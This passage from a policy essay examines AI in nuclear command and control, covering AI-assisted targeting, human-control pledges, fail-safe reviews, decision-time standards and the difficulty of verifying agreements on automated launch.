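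The evidence on how people use the time AI saves is thin and mostly comes from conventional war. Agahi writes that American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, and that this greatly reduced targeting time. She cites the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. If she is right, those involved used too little of the saved time to check the intelligence. One strike can't show how often this happens, and human analysts also pass on bad intelligence.

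Evidence from nuclear command is mixed. Blair described a procedure that now starts sooner, while Chambers and colleagues described conference calls that have become more conversational. Both changes came from choices about procedure, so better software will not necessarily increase the pressure on a president. That will depend on when officers call and how hard they push for an answer.

Kimball also worries about the plans prepared before a crisis. A president chooses from existing options, so software that helped write them could shape the choice years in advance. Human review of these plans would not reduce the time available for a decision, because planners work in peacetime.

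### How a pledge could fail in a crisis

A government could drop its pledge quickly if software already handled most of the steps leading to a launch. Suppose one program combined the sensor data, another recommended a response and a third wrote the launch order. Engineers might then be able to remove the only remaining human step, approval, quickly by changing a permission. A state whose officers carried out each step would first have to design and test a replacement for them. The promise to keep people involved in "informing" the decision therefore gives more protection than the promise about the decision alone.

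Most leaders are reluctant to give up control, which makes automated nuclear retaliation less likely. The danger is greater where a leader fears that an order to retaliate would not get out. North Korea's law on automatic strikes suits a ruler in that position, and the country has made no pledge that would conflict with it.

Public statements are also poor evidence of secret arrangements. Eisenhower's predelegation of authority to use nuclear weapons stayed secret for decades, and a government that automated part of its retaliation out of fear might hide that from its public too.

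### Fail-safe reviews and operating standards

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants every nuclear state to review its systems with AI in mind. In its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams describes a fail-safe review as a regular, independent check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental or unauthorised use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

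Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions that earlier reviews could rely on: that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement remains central. She also doubts that the debate about human control goes far enough. If AI speeds up events until people need its help to keep up, it is unclear what would count as meaningful control.

Reviewers could test a new system by feeding it the readings from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and checking how it described them. They could also run exercises in which the software gave wrong assessments with high confidence, count how often officers noticed, and record how many minutes remained when the president joined the call. Such a review would not need a treaty or a rival's consent, and its results could stay secret. But a secret review would not reassure other governments, and the government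 that ran it could ignore findings that would be expensive to act on.

Operating standards would turn the pledges into rules that staff could follow. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must convert the political principle into operational safeguards. The most obvious standard is a minimum time for the decision, but it collides with launch on warning. Suppose that the minimum were five minutes. On the earlier estimates:

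- An American president would have ten minutes in an attack by land-based missiles, so the standard would change nothing.
- In a submarine attack on the silos with a 15-minute flight, he would have one and a half minutes. The United States would have to give up launching those missiles before impact.
- Russia's leaders, facing missiles from American submarines, would have no time left at all, so they could never meet the standard and still save their silo missiles.

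The states with the least time to decide therefore have the most reason to refuse a time standard. They could accept one only if they were willing to absorb a first strike before retaliating or to use something like Winnefeld's delayed order.

Other standards would add few or no minutes to the decision. The system could be designed never to launch if the person responsible did not respond. The display could show which sensors support a warning and which detect nothing, a comparison that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Warning software could have no electronic connection to the equipment that sends launch orders, so that a person had to carry the decision from one to the other. A government that feared decapitation would find the rule about silence hardest to accept, because a dead man's switch appeals to such a government by launching when no one responds.

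### A binding agreement and the problem of checking it

A treaty could commit states to such rules, but the 2025 votes make one unlikely soon. The American, British and French pledge is the most demanding existing promise, and the nuclear states could start by adopting it together. In 2024, Dean suggested such a joint position among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It would need only a political declaration and would close most of the gaps in China's wording.

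Pledges of human control are much harder to verify than missile numbers, because satellites can count missiles in their silos. Inspectors would have to establish that no computer could send a valid launch order without a person. American nuclear command consists of about 250 systems. If one of them contained a hidden connection that allowed such an order, inspectors who examined 25 systems at random would have about a one-in-ten chance of examining that one, and they might not recognise the connection. A state could also install software for automatic launch after the inspectors left.

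No government is likely to allow such an inspection anyway, because it would show a rival how to disable the command system. A state therefore faces the same obstacle whether it wants to prove that it has an automatic system or that it doesn't.

Physical barriers would be easier to demonstrate than software. A government could show foreign experts a launch control centre, perhaps a decommissioned site or a replica, where two officers must turn keys by hand. That would show how the equipment works, but it would not prove that every working site was built the same way or that no missile had a second launch circuit.

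The incentive to cheat may be smaller than in other arms agreements. A hidden automatic system adds nothing to deterrence, and a state that revealed one would expose the violation. A secret system also gives a rival no extra ability to strike first, and it makes accidental war more likely, which endangers the cheater too. For these reasons, a secure state might accept an agreement it couldn't fully check. They would matter less to a government that wanted such a system partly to reassure its own leaders, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.
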